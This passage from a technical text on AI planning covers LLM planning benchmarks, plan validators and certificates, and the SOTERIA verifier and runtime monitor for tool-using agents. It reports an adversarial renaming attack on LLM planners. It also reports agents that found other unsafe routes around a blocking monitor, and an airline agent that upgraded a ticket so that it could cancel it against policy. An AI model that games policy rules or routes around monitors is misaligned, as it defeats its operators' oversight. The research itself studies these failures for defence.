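A year later, the best models still solved far fewer tasks than planners. *Can LLM-Reasoning Models Replace Classical Planning?* (Goebel and Zips, 2025) tested nine language models on 93 tasks from five standard domains. The best two, OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet in its "thinking" mode, each solved 63.4 per cent. The planner Fast Downward, given ten minutes per task, solved all but two.

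### Proposing and checking

In 2024, Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues proposed a division of labour called LLM-Modulo:

1. The language model proposes a plan.
2. A sound checker (one that never accepts an invalid plan) tests it.
3. If the plan fails, the language model receives the error and tries again.

Suppose the model proposes pick(p,Store), move(Store,Office), drop(p,Office). The checker reports that the second action needs link(Store,Office), which is false, and the model tries again.

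Any plan that passes the check is valid for the domain model, however bad the language model is. But the language model may never propose a valid plan, and a hundred rejected proposals don't prove that no plan exists. A planner with a complete search can prove this, if it has enough time and memory.

A model that misunderstands a task may misunderstand it every time, so the benefit of retries has to be measured. It can't be calculated by assuming that attempts are independent. Under that assumption, if each attempt had a 40 per cent chance of success, at least one of three attempts would succeed 78 per cent of the time.

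### A test against competition planners

The researchers who had language models write search heuristics have also tested them at writing plans. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) uses eight domains from the 2023 learning competition, and its results now include Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, a 2026 model. The researchers generated 45 new tasks per domain, 360 in all, so no model could have seen the answers. The tasks are far bigger than those in PlanBench, where Blocksworld tasks have at most five blocks and need at most 16 actions. The new Blocksworld tasks have up to 477 blocks, and some plans exceed 1,000 actions.

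Each prompt contained the PDDL domain and problem files, two solved examples from other domains, and a checklist of common mistakes. The models had one attempt per task and no tools. VAL, a standard plan validator, checked each plan. The three planners were LAMA and two winners from the 2023 competition, DecStar (for finding plans quickly) and Scorpion Maidu (for satisficing planning). Each had 30 minutes and 8 GiB of memory per task.

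| Domain (45 tasks each) | LAMA | DecStar | Scorpion Maidu | GPT-5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3.1 Pro, names replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 28 | 26 | 29 | 21 | 34 | 31 |
| Childsnack (making and serving sandwiches) | 18 | 31 | 23 | 38 | 44 | 40 |
| Floortile (painting tiles) | 10 | 10 | 21 | 10 | 25 | 18 |
| Miconic (running a lift) | 45 | 45 | 45 | 35 | 36 | 35 |
| Rovers | 34 | 28 | 31 | 14 | 16 | 15 |
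| Sokoban | 21 | 17 | 22 | 15 | 15 | 14 |
| Spanner | 15 | 38 | 30 | 45 | 45 | 44 |
| Transport | 33 | 32 | 33 | 27 | 30 | 34 |
| Total (360) | 204 | 227 | 234 | 205 | 245 | 231 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245 tasks and the best planner solved 234. Among earlier models, GPT-3.5 solved none of these tasks, GPT-4.1 solved 20 and GPT-5 solved 205. Some of the valid plans had several hundred actions, and GPT-5 wrote one with 1,729.

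The lead over the planners is less certain than the progress. Eleven tasks is a small margin when each model had a single attempt, and it depends on two domains, Childsnack and Spanner. Without them, Scorpion Maidu leads by 181 tasks to 156. Corrêa and colleagues note that language models do especially well where the same pattern of actions repeats, as it does in Childsnack and Spanner. Spanner is also the domain where delete relaxation misleads planners. Planners keep a clear lead in Miconic, Rovers and Sokoban, and a narrow one in Transport.

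Gemini 3.1 Pro and Scorpion Maidu have such different strengths that it makes sense to use both. Running both on every task and keeping any plan that passed VAL would have solved at least 279 of the 360.

The planners need far less computing power, though. They ran on one processor core and typically solved tasks within seconds. DeepSeek R1, one of the other models in the test, needs over 1,000 GiB of graphics-card memory, about 125 times the planners' memory limit. It solved only 157 tasks. Corrêa and colleagues say that energy use and waiting time differ by orders of magnitude, but they don't give figures per task.

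Counting solved tasks also doesn't measure how good the plans are, as *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems* (2026) points out. In Blocksworld, Gemini 3.1 Pro often put every block on the table and then built the goal from scratch. Suppose ten blocks form a tower and the goal is only to have the top one on the table. Lifting that block and putting it down takes two actions, but taking the whole tower apart and rebuilding the rest takes 34. Both plans would count as a success in this test. Corrêa and colleagues say that classical planners still have a decisive advantage in optimal planning.

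### What the renaming test shows

The last column of the table comes from a second version of the test, in which random strings replaced the names of all actions, predicates and objects. The courier's pick schema might become:

```
(:action k3vt
  :parameters (?a ?b)
  :precondition (and (w8 ?b) (zr2 ?a ?b) (m5))
  :effect (and (hq9 ?a) (not (zr2 ?a ?b)) (not (m5))))
```

A planner solves this version exactly as before, because it never uses the meaning of a name. A language model can no longer use the names to infer that you have to pick something up before you can drop it, so it must derive this from the preconditions and effects.

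Every model solved fewer tasks after renaming, except GPT-3.5, which had solved none of the original tasks. DeepSeek R1 solved 41 per cent fewer, GPT-5 26 per cent fewer and Gemini 3.1 Pro 6 per cent fewer. Gemini also wrote much longer reasoning on renamed tasks and sometimes reached its limit of 65,536 tokens (word fragments).

A model that has read a lot about Sokoban may still recognise the puzzle under its new names and fall back on what it remembers. Corrêa and colleagues checked for this in Gemini's reasoning, which Google makes available, and found that Gemini 3.1 Pro consistently identified Blocksworld, Floortile, Sokoban and Transport from their structure alone. It never identified Childsnack, Miconic, Rovers or Spanner.

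If recognition were what kept the score up, renaming should do more damage in the four domains that Gemini didn't recognise. It didn't:

| Domains | Solved with normal names | Solved with random names | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| The four it recognised | 104 | 97 | 7 |
| The four it didn't | 141 | 134 | 7 |

So recognising the domain is probably not the main reason for Gemini's score on renamed tasks. But the comparison is rough, because with one attempt per task, differences of this size may be chance. In the recognised domains, Gemini solved seven fewer tasks after renaming. It solved eleven fewer across three of them but four more in Transport, and it's hard to see why random names would make Transport easier. An older model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, solved ten more Spanner tasks after renaming. A model may also be familiar with a kind of puzzle without naming it in its reasoning.

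Renaming also can't separate reasoning from learned strategies. A model that learned in training to clear the blocks onto the table first can still apply that strategy once it has worked out which string means "on". Because the tasks are new, the model can't have memorised the plans, and the planner also reuses its methods from one task to the next. For someone who only wants valid plans, it doesn't much matter where the strategy came from, unless nobody has written about that kind of task.

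A smaller experiment varied how many names were changed. Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi (2026), in *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs*, gave an older model, Qwen 2.5-72B, the same 40 Blocksworld tasks five times, replacing more of the predicate and action names each time. With 0, 25, 50, 75 and 100 per cent of the names replaced, the model solved 67.5, 62.5, 47.5, 37.5 and 40 per cent of the tasks. It never declined to answer, but it wrote more malformed and inapplicable actions. With only 40 tasks, the differences between successive levels are unreliable, but the overall drop from 27 solved tasks to 16 fits the larger study.

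### Names chosen to mislead

Random strings only remove information, whereas a misleading name gives false information. Suppose we rename the courier's pick action "release" and its drop action "grasp". The correct plan now starts with release(p,Store) and ends with grasp(p,Office). A model that relies on the names will start with grasp(p,Store), which is inapplicable because the robot isn't holding anything.

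Obadinma and Zhu (2026), in *Adversarially Attacking Symbolic Vocabulary Vulnerabilities In LLM Planners*, trained a small language model to invent names that make other models fail. They rewarded it whenever a target model's plan missed the goal, and gave it a smaller reward for choosing words far in meaning from the originals. A symbolic solver confirmed that every renamed task was still solvable. They then tested two reasoning models from 2025 on unlocking a door with a key, walking to an object, and stacking blocks, with the tasks given in ordinary language. The last column gives results when a checker explained each failure and the model had up to three attempts.

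| Task | Model | Normal names | Random words | Misleading names | Misleading names, with a checker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unlock a door | DeepSeek R1 | 83% | 73% | 14% | 27% |
| Unlock a door | o4-mini | 93% | 57% | 16% | 32% |
| Go to an object | DeepSeek R1 | 97% | 94% | 29% | 74% |
| Go to an object | o4-mini | 100% | 94% | 60% | 76% |
| Blocksworld | DeepSeek R1 | 89% | 56% | 33% | 76% |
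| Blocksworld | o4-mini | 92% | 44% | 40% | 44% |

Unlocking a door is an easy task, and the right choice of words cut R1's success on it from 83 to 14 per cent.

The final column also gives some evidence about generate-and-check. In Blocksworld, three independent attempts would have raised R1 from 33 to about 70 per cent, and with the checker it reached 76. Three independent attempts would have raised o4-mini from 40 to 78 per cent, but with the checker it reached only 44. So a checker's feedback can help one model a lot and another hardly at all, and a developer would need to measure its effect on the model they intend to use.

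Using a solver for the search didn't help when a language model had to write the solver's input. In one such system, R1 translated the task into an optimisation problem. Its success rate at unlocking the door fell from 98 per cent with normal names to 3 per cent with misleading ones.

When Obadinma and Zhu asked R1 to guess the ordinary meaning of each misleading name from the task description, it got most of them right. It usually succeeded at the walking task when it planned with its own guesses in place of those names. If a system has cryptic or outdated names, it is therefore sensible to have the model translate them before planning. Very few real systems have names that somebody optimised to cause failures, so these figures are closer to a worst case than to what a user should expect.

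### Tasks in ordinary language

Most people who ask an agent to do something don't supply PDDL, and they may ask for something impossible. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues tested both situations with 50 tasks they wrote in five domains: Blocksworld, moving balls with two grippers, parcel logistics, assigning traffic to servers, and placing patients in hospital beds. They gave language models a prose description of the rules and the situation, then checked the models' actions against a hidden PDDL model. Forty tasks were solvable, with shortest plans of 2 to 63 actions, and the other ten were impossible.

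The experiment had two settings. *Offline*, the model returned a complete plan or declared the task unsolvable. *Online*, it acted one step at a time, using tools that also let it ask for the rules or the current state. Its first inapplicable action ended the episode, because such an action might be dangerous in a real system. The experiment covered four models, six ways of prompting them offline and three kinds of online agent, for a total of 1,800 episodes.

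| | Offline | Online |
|---|---|---|
| Best configuration, solvable tasks | 78% | 40% |
| All configurations together, solvable tasks | 38% | 21% |
| Unsolvable tasks recognised | 22 of 240 | 10 of 120 |

GPT-4o produced both of the best results. For the offline result, the prompt told it to reason step by step before giving its plan. "Tree of Thoughts", a more elaborate method in which the model proposes and scores several partial plans, used about 22 times as many tokens as simply asking for a plan, and it did worse for three of the four models.

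Actions whose preconditions didn't hold caused 89 per cent of the offline failures and 84 per cent of the online ones. The online agents could have avoided many of these failures by querying the state. Their instructions advised them to do so when unsure, but they did it before only 7 per cent of their actions. Adding a critic, a second call to the same model that reviewed each proposed action, reduced the share of episodes ending in such a failure only from 67 to 66 per cent. The critic could see only what the agent had seen, so it wasn't the sound checker that LLM-Modulo requires.

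The models recognised 9 per cent of unsolvable tasks, and more than half of the offline successes came from a single task in which no gripper could ever pick up a ball. A model given an unsolvable task will probably return a plan anyway, and that plan will be wrong. Only one of the 1,440 episodes on solvable tasks ended with a claim that there was no plan.

### Why acting should be no harder

You might expect acting to be harder than planning on paper, but Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues prove that in their test it needn't be. An online agent can always do this:

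1. Make four queries, which return everything in the offline description.
2. Work out a complete plan, exactly as the offline model would.
3. Carry out the actions one at a time, then submit.

Only the agent changes the world and every action is deterministic, so a plan that is valid offline also works online. The agent can make 20 tool calls, or three times the length of the shortest plan if that is more, so the limit doesn't get in the way either. The courier task would need 4 + 4 + 1 = 9 of its 20 calls. Agents could therefore repeat any offline success online, and the fall from 78 to 40 per cent must come from the agents.

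The proof shows that such an agent could exist, but none of the three agents in the experiment had to work this way. Each chose one action at a time and could start acting before it had a plan. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues think this overconfidence is the likely cause. That seems plausible, but they would have to test an agent that plans first to confirm it. Such an agent would be easy to build, and a developer whose agent could make serious mistakes should probably build it, with a checker between the second and third steps.

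### How the two studies fit together

One study concludes that language models rival the best planners, and the other that they mostly can't plan. They differ in nearly every respect that matters:

| | Corrêa and colleagues | Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Best model | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-4o |
| Reasoning models | Included | Excluded on purpose |
| Solvable tasks | 360, some needing over 1,000 actions | 40, needing 2 to 63 actions |
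| Input | PDDL, with two solved examples | Prose, with no examples |
| An inapplicable action | Invalidates the plan | Invalidates the plan offline, ends the episode online |
| Unsolvable tasks | None | Ten |

The studies disagree mostly because they tested different models. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues tested GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and a smaller version of each, and they say that models trained for long reasoning may behave differently. In Corrêa and colleagues' test, GPT-5 solved 205 tasks, while GPT-4.1, which is newer than GPT-4o but isn't a reasoning model either, solved 20.

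GPT-4o scored higher than the newer Gemini 3.1 Pro, 78 per cent against 68, because it was tested on much smaller tasks, so the figures can't be compared. DeepSeek R1's results give an idea of how much size matters. It solved 89 per cent of Obadinma and Zhu's Blocksworld tasks, which are based on PlanBench, but only 19 of Corrêa and colleagues' 45 (42 per cent).

The effect of the input format is less clear, because neither study tested the same model on the same tasks in both forms. The format probably helped the models in the larger test, since PDDL states every precondition exactly and the solved examples show what an answer should look like.

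The penalty for an illegal move matters less than it seems to, because a single inapplicable action also ruins an offline plan. But a reasoning model planning offline can try move(Store,Office) in its notes, find that there is no link and reject the move before it answers, while an online agent that tries the same move fails immediately. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues acknowledge that reporting the error and letting the agent continue would favour online agents.

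Even models of the right kind vary in how well they plan. When La Malfa and colleagues had models write plans directly for PlanBench tasks, Gemini-3-Flash solved nearly all of them and GPT-5.4 solved fewer than half. Anyone who intends to rely on a particular model should test it on tasks of the size they expect.

### Models released since mid-2026

The closest evidence for the newest models comes from Merler and colleagues, whose coding agents wrote reusable programs for simulated robots. In the 16 environments with an existing planner, GPT-6 Astra's programs beat it in 15, Claude Opus 5's in 12 and GPT-5.6 Sol's in 9. These models could run experiments and correct their code before the test began, which a model writing a plan in one attempt can't do, so their scores are a poor guide to how many of Corrêa and colleagues' 360 tasks they would solve. The robot tests also didn't measure whether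 the models can tell when a task has no solution.

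## Checking a plan before it runs

A program can test a complete plan from a planner or a language model against the domain model before the robot moves. Corrêa and colleagues used the program VAL to check the language models' plans in their experiment. Howey, Long and Fox (2004) describe in *VAL* how the program began as a tool for a planning competition whose entrants produced several thousand plans.

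### What a validator does

If actions have no durations, the validator only has to apply the transition rule over and over:

```
s = initial state
for each action a in the plan:
    if a precondition of a is false in s: report it and stop
    s = (s ∖ Del(a)) ∪ Add(a)
if the goal is false in s: report it
otherwise: report that the plan is valid
```

Suppose a language model puts the courier's last two actions in the wrong order, so that the robot tries to drop the parcel before reaching the Office:

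| Step | Action | Preconditions | State afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | pick(p,Store) | All true | at(Store), holding(p), clean(Lab) |
| 2 | move(Store,Lab) | All true | at(Lab), holding(p) |
| 3 | drop(p,Office) | holding(p) is true, at(Office) is false | – |
| 4 | move(Lab,Office) | Not reached | – |

The plan fails at step 3. VAL can also output advice for repairing a plan, which here would be to make at(Office) true before the drop. The advice doesn't include an action that would achieve this, but Howey and colleagues describe automatic repairs in simple cases, such as when a suitable action is already in the plan. Here, move(Lab,Office) comes one step too late, so swapping the last two actions fixes the plan.

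If the third action were drop(p,Lab), every action would be applicable, but the robot would arrive in the Office without the parcel. Howey and colleagues call such a plan executable but not valid, because the goal is false in the final state.

Durations make checking harder because VAL must also test any condition that has to hold between an action's start and its end. If a number changes continuously, testing it at both ends isn't enough. One of the paper's examples is the condition t⁴ − 3t + 1 > 0 for times between 0 and 3. The expression is 1 at the start and 73 at the end, but −1 at t = 1. VAL therefore has to find where the expression crosses zero. This is difficult in general, so VAL restricts the kinds of continuous change it accepts.

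### Why checking is cheaper than planning

Validating the courier's four-action plan takes ten lookups, one for each of its nine preconditions and one for the single goal atom. With twenty parcels, the shortest plan has 118 actions and validating it takes 276 lookups, but a planner looking for a plan has a search space of over two quadrillion possible arrangements of the robot and parcels.

Checking a plan takes time proportional to its length, whereas deciding whether a plan exists is PSPACE-complete. Checking is slow only when the plan is very long, as it can be in the Tower of Hanoi.

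A written-out plan is easy to check, so it serves as its own proof of validity. A planner's report that no plan exists, or that its plan is optimal, is harder to check and could be wrong because of a bug. Eriksson, Röger and Helmert (2017), in *Unsolvability Certificates for Classical Planning*, note that researchers have published several flawed algorithms for one common way of pruning a search.

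### Proving that no plan exists

Suppose someone locks the door between the Garage and the Office, and the goal is in(p,Office) ∧ clean(Lab). The only way into the Office is now through the Lab, so no plan exists. Eriksson and colleagues prove such claims with a set of states that has three properties:

1. It includes the initial state.
2. It includes no goal state.
3. No action leads out of it.

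The robot starts inside this set and can never leave, so it can never reach the goal. For the courier, the set can be the union of two groups:

- Group A: every state in which the Lab isn't clean.
- Group B: every state in which the robot is in neither the Lab nor the Office, and the parcel isn't in the Office.

The initial state is in group B. Neither group contains a goal state, because clean(Lab) is false throughout group A and in(p,Office) is false throughout group B. From group A, no action can make the Lab clean again. From group B, moving into the Lab leads to group A, and every other applicable action leaves the state in group B. A verifier can confirm this from two short formulas and 18 ground actions, without searching.

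Every unsolvable task has a certificate of this kind, because the set of all reachable states is always one. That set can be exponentially large, so the certificate needs a compact representation. Eriksson and colleagues identify several, including decision diagrams, that let a verifier do the three checks in time polynomial in the size of the task and the certificate.

Ordinary planners can also produce certificates as they search. A forward search records each state it expands and adds a formula for each state that its heuristic identifies as a dead end. With the delete relaxation, the formula is true when every atom the relaxed task can't reach is false. Once the courier has entered the Lab, this formula is ¬clean(Lab), which describes group A.

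Eriksson and colleagues tested this on 702 unsolvable tasks, using A* with two different heuristics. The planner had 30 minutes per task and the verifier four hours:

| Heuristic | Proved unsolvable, no certificate | Proved unsolvable, with certificate | Certificate verified |
|---|---|---|---|
| h-max | 212 | 136 | 123 |
| Merge-and-shrink (groups similar states) | 223 | 191 | 155 |

Anyone who required a verified certificate would therefore have lost 42 per cent of the h-max results and 30 per cent of the others. The programs were a first attempt and nobody had tuned them for speed, so the losses could well be smaller now.

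However, Wang and Abdulaziz (2025) explain in *Formally Verified Certification of Unsolvability of Temporal Planning Problems* that for most planning languages, the worst-case certificate length is exponential in the size of the task, whatever the format, unless NP = PSPACE, which few computer scientists believe. They extend certification to tasks with durations and concurrent actions.

### Proving that a plan is cheapest

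To prove that a plan of cost 4 is optimal, it is enough to show that no plan costs less than 4. Dold, Helmert and colleagues (2025), in *Pseudo-Boolean Proof Logging for Optimal Classical Planning*, do this by adding the cost so far to the previous argument. For the courier's original task, with every door open, the certificate could contain these lower bounds:

| In the current state | Cost so far is at least |
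|---|---|
| The robot is outside the Store, or the parcel is in the gripper or outside the Store | 1 |
| The robot is in the Office, or is holding the parcel in the Lab or Garage | 2 |
| The robot is holding the parcel in the Office | 3 |
| The parcel is lying in the Office | 4 |

None of the rows applies to the initial state, so a cost of 0 is consistent with the table. Each action preserves the bounds. For example, the robot can drop the parcel in the Office only if it is holding it there. Reaching that state costs at least 3, and the drop adds 1. The last row applies to every goal state, so no plan can cost less than 4.

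The certificates consist of linear inequalities over variables that are 0 or 1. VAL checks the plan and calculates its cost, and a separate program checks the proof that no plan has a lower cost. That program relies only on a few rules of arithmetic and logic, so a bug in the planner can't make it accept a false claim.

Dold and colleagues modify A* to write the proof while it searches. The final cost is unknown until A* finds a plan, so it uses placeholders and fills them in at the end. The proof must also justify every heuristic estimate that A* used to rule out part of the search. They show how to do this for h-max and for pattern databases, which store exact costs for a simplified task. They argue that writing the proof slows A* by at most a constant factor, provided that writing the heuristic's own proofs also adds at most a constant factor.

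### Checking the checker

A validator can have bugs too. VAL is a C++ program with many speed optimisations, which make it hard to confirm that it follows PDDL's rules exactly. One remedy is to write the validator in a proof assistant, a program that checks every step of a mathematical proof, and prove that the validator accepts only valid plans. According to Wang and Abdulaziz, researchers have done this for both classical and temporal planning.

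A certificate that a planning task is unsolvable is convincing only if the translation from the task to the certified problem is also correct. Work on unsolvability has used the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL to address this.

Researchers could verify the planner itself in the same way, but planners are large, heavily optimised and constantly changing. If a planner produces certificates, only the much smaller program that checks them needs a correctness proof. Verifying the checker seems the better use of effort, although it doesn't guarantee that the planner will find an answer.

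Even a verified validator depends on somebody's definition of a valid plan. Howey and colleagues note that two planners could both be proven sound and still differ on which plans are valid, because each proof uses its authors' reading of the planning language. A validator could likewise be proven correct whether it applies an action's deletions or its additions first, although the two orders can lead to different states.

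### Branching plans for agents that call tools

A fixed list of actions is rarely enough for an agent that calls software tools, because its next step depends on what the tools return. For example, an airline's agent that is asked to cancel a reservation must first look up the booking to check whether the airline's policy allows it.

He, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *SOTERIA*, check such plans with two kinds of rules. A *tool contract* applies to a single call. It gives a precondition on the tool's inputs and a postcondition on its result. For example, a payment tool might require a positive amount and guarantee that it returns a confirmation number. A *policy rule* applies to the whole sequence of calls. One airline rule is that an agent must not cancel a reservation until it has checked that the passenger hasn't already flown any of the flights:

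∀c ∈ Cancel ∃c′ ∈ NoFlown (c′ ≺ c ∧ c′.id = c.id ∧ c′.result = true)

This rule requires that before every cancellation c, a check c′ confirmed that no flights on the same reservation had been flown. Other rules restrict where data comes from. For example, one requires the agent to calculate a refund from the reservation it looked up. A language model drafts the contracts and rules from the company's policy documents, and a person then corrects them.

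SOTERIA represents a plan as a *guarded transition system*. This is a graph whose nodes are stages of the task and whose arrows are tool calls. A condition on an arrow, called a guard, determines whether the agent may follow it. Here is a simplified version of the paper's plan for cancelling reservation RES123, under a policy that allows cancellation within 24 hours of booking:

```
LOOKUP:       resv = get_reservation(RES123)   -> CHECK_AGE
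CHECK_AGE:    hrs = hours since resv was made  -> CHECK_RULES
CHECK_RULES:  if hrs <= 24                     -> DO_CANCEL
              otherwise                        -> NOT_PERMITTED
DO_CANCEL:    cancel_reservation(RES123)       -> DONE
```

The plan looks reasonable, but it leaves out the check for flown flights. SOTERIA translates it into a program for Dafny, an automated program verifier, which has to prove three things:

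- **Contracts:** the inputs of every call satisfy the tool's precondition.
- **Progress:** the agent can reach every stage and can't get stuck there. If the guards were hrs < 24 and hrs > 24, a booking exactly 24 hours old would match neither, and the proof would fail.
- **Policy:** every possible path through the plan obeys every rule.

For the policy proof, SOTERIA adds variables that exist only in the Dafny program. They record each call's number, inputs and result, and which results contributed to each variable. At each end point, Dafny tries to prove from these records that the rules hold. On the path to NOT_PERMITTED, the agent cancels nothing, so the rule about flown flights holds. On the path to DONE, the records contain a cancellation but no check, so the proof fails.

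SOTERIA then passes the broken rule back to the language model, which has up to eight retries to fix the plan. To keep plans short, the model can call ready-made sub-plans for standard procedures. SOTERIA verifies each sub-plan separately, and the main plan relies only on the sub-plan's contract. In a test on airline tasks, 65 of 68 plans passed verification with sub-plans, compared with 38 of 60 without them.

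### Blocking calls during the run

Verification alone doesn't ensure that the agent follows the plan. SOTERIA shows the language model the remaining steps but usually lets it choose its own calls, so it can look up another reservation if the customer asks, for example. If no version of the plan passes every check, SOTERIA uses the best one.

A monitor therefore tests each call before it runs, by adding it to the record of earlier calls and evaluating the rules on the extended record. If the agent tries to cancel RES123 without first checking for flown flights, the monitor blocks the call and gives the reason. The agent can then run the check and, if it passes, try again. If a tool returns a result that breaks its contract, SOTERIA aborts the run, because the proofs depend on the contract being correct.

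Blocking can't enforce rules about what must happen later, such as reading a file back after writing it. SOTERIA checks that the plan includes such steps and, at the end of the task, that the agent has carried them out.

Showing an agent an approved way forward may be as important as blocking its unsafe actions. Dantas and colleagues describe an experiment in which 94 per cent of tool-using agents' unsafe actions were blocked. In most settings, the agents still completed fewer than 5 per cent of tasks both safely and correctly, because they found other unsafe routes. This is a single study, and Dantas and colleagues rate the certainty of most of the field's main claims as very low.

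### How well SOTERIA worked

He and colleagues tested SOTERIA on 207 tasks with four language models. The baselines were the same models with no safeguards and with each of three existing safeguards. A task counted as a success only if the agent completed it without breaking any rule. The table shows SOTERIA's success rate, with the best baseline's in brackets:

| Model | Airline (50 tasks) | Retail (114 tasks) | Files and documents (43 tasks) |
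|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 60.0% (50.0%) | 35.1% (20.2%) | 11.6% (2.3%) |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 62.0% (36.0%) | 45.6% (38.6%) | 16.3% (2.3%) |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 70.0% (30.0%) | 56.1% (31.6%) | 9.3% (4.7%) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 88.0% (56.0%) | 90.4% (46.5%) | 18.6% (11.6%) |

On average, SOTERIA's success rate was 1.7 times that of the best baselines. It broke no rules in any task, a conformance rate of 100 per cent, while no baseline exceeded 93 per cent.

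Part of SOTERIA's gain in success comes from how the test counts violations. If you ignore violations and compare only task completion, its average advantage over the best baselines falls to about 1.2 times. On the file and document tasks, Opus completed fewer tasks with SOTERIA (18.6 per cent) than with no safeguards (30.2 per cent).

In retail, the plans seem to have made Opus more likely to finish the task itself. Without them, it often gathered all the necessary information but then transferred the customer to a human instead of making the exchange.

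He and colleagues also added SOTERIA's parts one at a time on the airline tasks:

| Version | GPT-5.4-mini: conformance | GPT-5.4-mini: success | Gemini 3 Flash: conformance | Gemini 3 Flash: success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unverified plan | 74% | 44% | 54% | 32% |
| With verification | 80% | 46% | 56% | 32% |
| With sub-plans too | 80% | 50% | 58% | 38% |
| With the monitor too | 100% | 60% | 100% | 62% |

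Most of the improvement came from the monitor. Proving a plan correct helped much less, presumably because the agents didn't always follow it.

The main results come from one attempt per task. In five repeated runs on the airline tasks with GPT-5.4-mini, SOTERIA succeeded 50.8 per cent of the time and AgentSpec, a rule-based monitor, 48.0 per cent. The confidence intervals overlapped, so SOTERIA's lead with that model is less certain, although it had only three planning retries in those runs. SOTERIA also cost more on the airline and retail tasks, where it made a new plan at each turn of the conversation. With Opus, an airline task cost about $0.80, compared with $0.32 without safeguards.

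### Valid plans can still be unsafe

The 100 per cent figure is almost guaranteed, because the monitor blocks calls that break the rules and the test counts violations of those same rules. It is useful evidence that the monitor works as designed, but it doesn't show that the rules are right. People spent a few hours per benchmark writing and checking the rules. While auditing their results, He and colleagues also corrected some rules and added missing ones.

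An agent could obey the rules and still defeat their purpose, as one of the researchers' examples shows. The full airline policy also allows cancellation if the ticket is in business class. An agent without safeguards upgraded a reservation to business class and then cancelled it. The researchers describe this as a workaround that the policy doesn't permit. But their two formal cancellation rules require only a check for flown flights and an earlier lookup that showed an eligible booking. An agent that upgraded the ticket, looked it up again and made the check would satisfy both. Someone would have to think of another rule to close that loophole.

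The classical proofs have the same limitation. The courier's four-action plan is valid and provably optimal, but it still makes the Lab dirty. Certificates can't be used to detect a faulty schema or a mistranslated goal.

Correct rules aren't enough if the information is wrong. If the airline's database hasn't yet recorded a flight that left an hour ago, the check that no flight has been flown returns "true", the result satisfies the tool's contract, and the monitor allows the cancellation. Similarly, a proof about the courier's plan can't account for a door that someone locks after the planner receives the initial state, so the robot has to watch for such changes while it acts.

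## Executing, monitoring and repairing a plan

The simplest way to carry out a plan is to run its actions in order and assume that each one works. If the courier robot's gripper fails to close on the parcel, the robot still drives to the Office and opens its empty gripper. At the other extreme, the robot could make a new plan after every action. Fikes, Hart and Nilsson (1972), in *Learning and Executing Generalized Robot Plans*, rejected this for Shakey as too slow. They reported that STRIPS took between two and twelve minutes to find plans of four to seven actions.

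### PLANEX and the triangle table

*Monitored Execution of Robot Plans Produced by STRIPS* (Fikes, 1971) describes PLANEX, an executor that skips actions that are no longer necessary, repeats actions that have failed, and calls STRIPS for a new plan only if the old one can't work.

To do this, PLANEX computes what must be true at each point for the rest of the plan to succeed. Fikes calls this set of conditions a *kernel*. The last kernel is the goal, and PLANEX computes the earlier ones by regression through the existing plan. For the courier's four-action plan, kernel 5 is {in(p,Office)} and kernel 4 is {at(Office), holding(p)}. The action between kernels 3 and 4, move(Lab,Office), adds at(Office) and requires at(Lab) and link(Lab,Office). Kernel 3, the condition to monitor while the robot is in the Lab, is therefore {at(Lab), link(Lab,Office), holding(p)}.

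Many atoms belong to several kernels, so PLANEX stores them all in one *triangle table*. Each row shows what an action needs, and each column shows where it comes from:

| Needed for | Initial state | pick(p,Store) | move(Store,Lab) | move(Lab,Office) | drop(p,Office) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. pick(p,Store) | at(Store), in(p,Store), free | | | | |
| 2. move(Store,Lab) | at(Store), link(Store,Lab) | – | | | |
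| 3. move(Lab,Office) | link(Lab,Office) | – | at(Lab) | | |
| 4. drop(p,Office) | – | holding(p) | – | at(Office) | |
| 5. the goal | – | – | – | – | in(p,Office) |

Kernel 3 consists of the atoms in the first three columns of rows 3 to 5. Those columns cover the initial state and the two actions already done.

Before each action, PLANEX looks for the highest-numbered kernel that is true. If it is the last kernel, the job is finished. Otherwise PLANEX runs that kernel's action, which may be the next one, a later one or one it has already tried. If no kernel is true, it replans. The table saves work because one false atom can rule out several kernels. For example, if link(Lab,Office) is false, kernels 1, 2 and 3 all fail. Fikes, Hart and Nilsson conjectured that PLANEX's order of testing the cells was the most efficient on average, but they had no proof.

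### Three surprises in the Lab

Suppose the robot is in the Lab with the parcel, about to leave for the Office, when somebody mops the Hall. Now clean(Hall) is true, which the planner didn't predict. But clean(Hall) isn't in kernel 3, so the robot carries on. An executor that compared the whole state with the prediction would have stopped unnecessarily.

If somebody locks the door between the Lab and the Office instead, no kernel is true and the robot needs a new plan. The shortest has five actions:

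move(Lab,Store), move(Store,Hall), move(Hall,Garage), move(Garage,Office), drop(p,Office)

PLANEX would give STRIPS each kernel as a separate goal, which might produce a short route back to the old plan. Here the four moves make kernel 4 true, and the last action of the old plan then achieves the original goal.

Finally, suppose a colleague takes the parcel from the gripper and carries it to the Office. Kernel 5 is now true, so the robot can stop where it is. A robot that checked only the preconditions of its next action would find that it could still drive to the Office. It would discover the problem only when it tried to drop a parcel it no longer had. The same would happen if the colleague had put the parcel down in the Lab, whereas PLANEX would replan at once, and the single action pick(p,Lab) would make kernel 3 true again. (SOTERIA's monitor tests something else, namely whether the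 next call would break a rule.)

All of this depends on the robot noticing the change. PLANEX tests kernels against a stored model of the world, which may be out of date. Fikes traces a run in which Shakey has to push three boxes together. Its model has one box in the wrong place, omits another and shows a closed door as open:

1. The robot bumps into the box it didn't know about, photographs it and tries again by another route.
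2. It finds that the first box isn't where the model has it, and a second picture shows that this box is already next to one of the others. PLANEX therefore skips the action that would have pushed them together.
3. At the door, the robot discovers that it is closed. STRIPS finds a five-action detour that brings the third box through another room, and PLANEX then returns to the last action of the original plan.

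Fikes presents this as an anticipated scenario, so it explains the design but isn't evidence of how often PLANEX worked.

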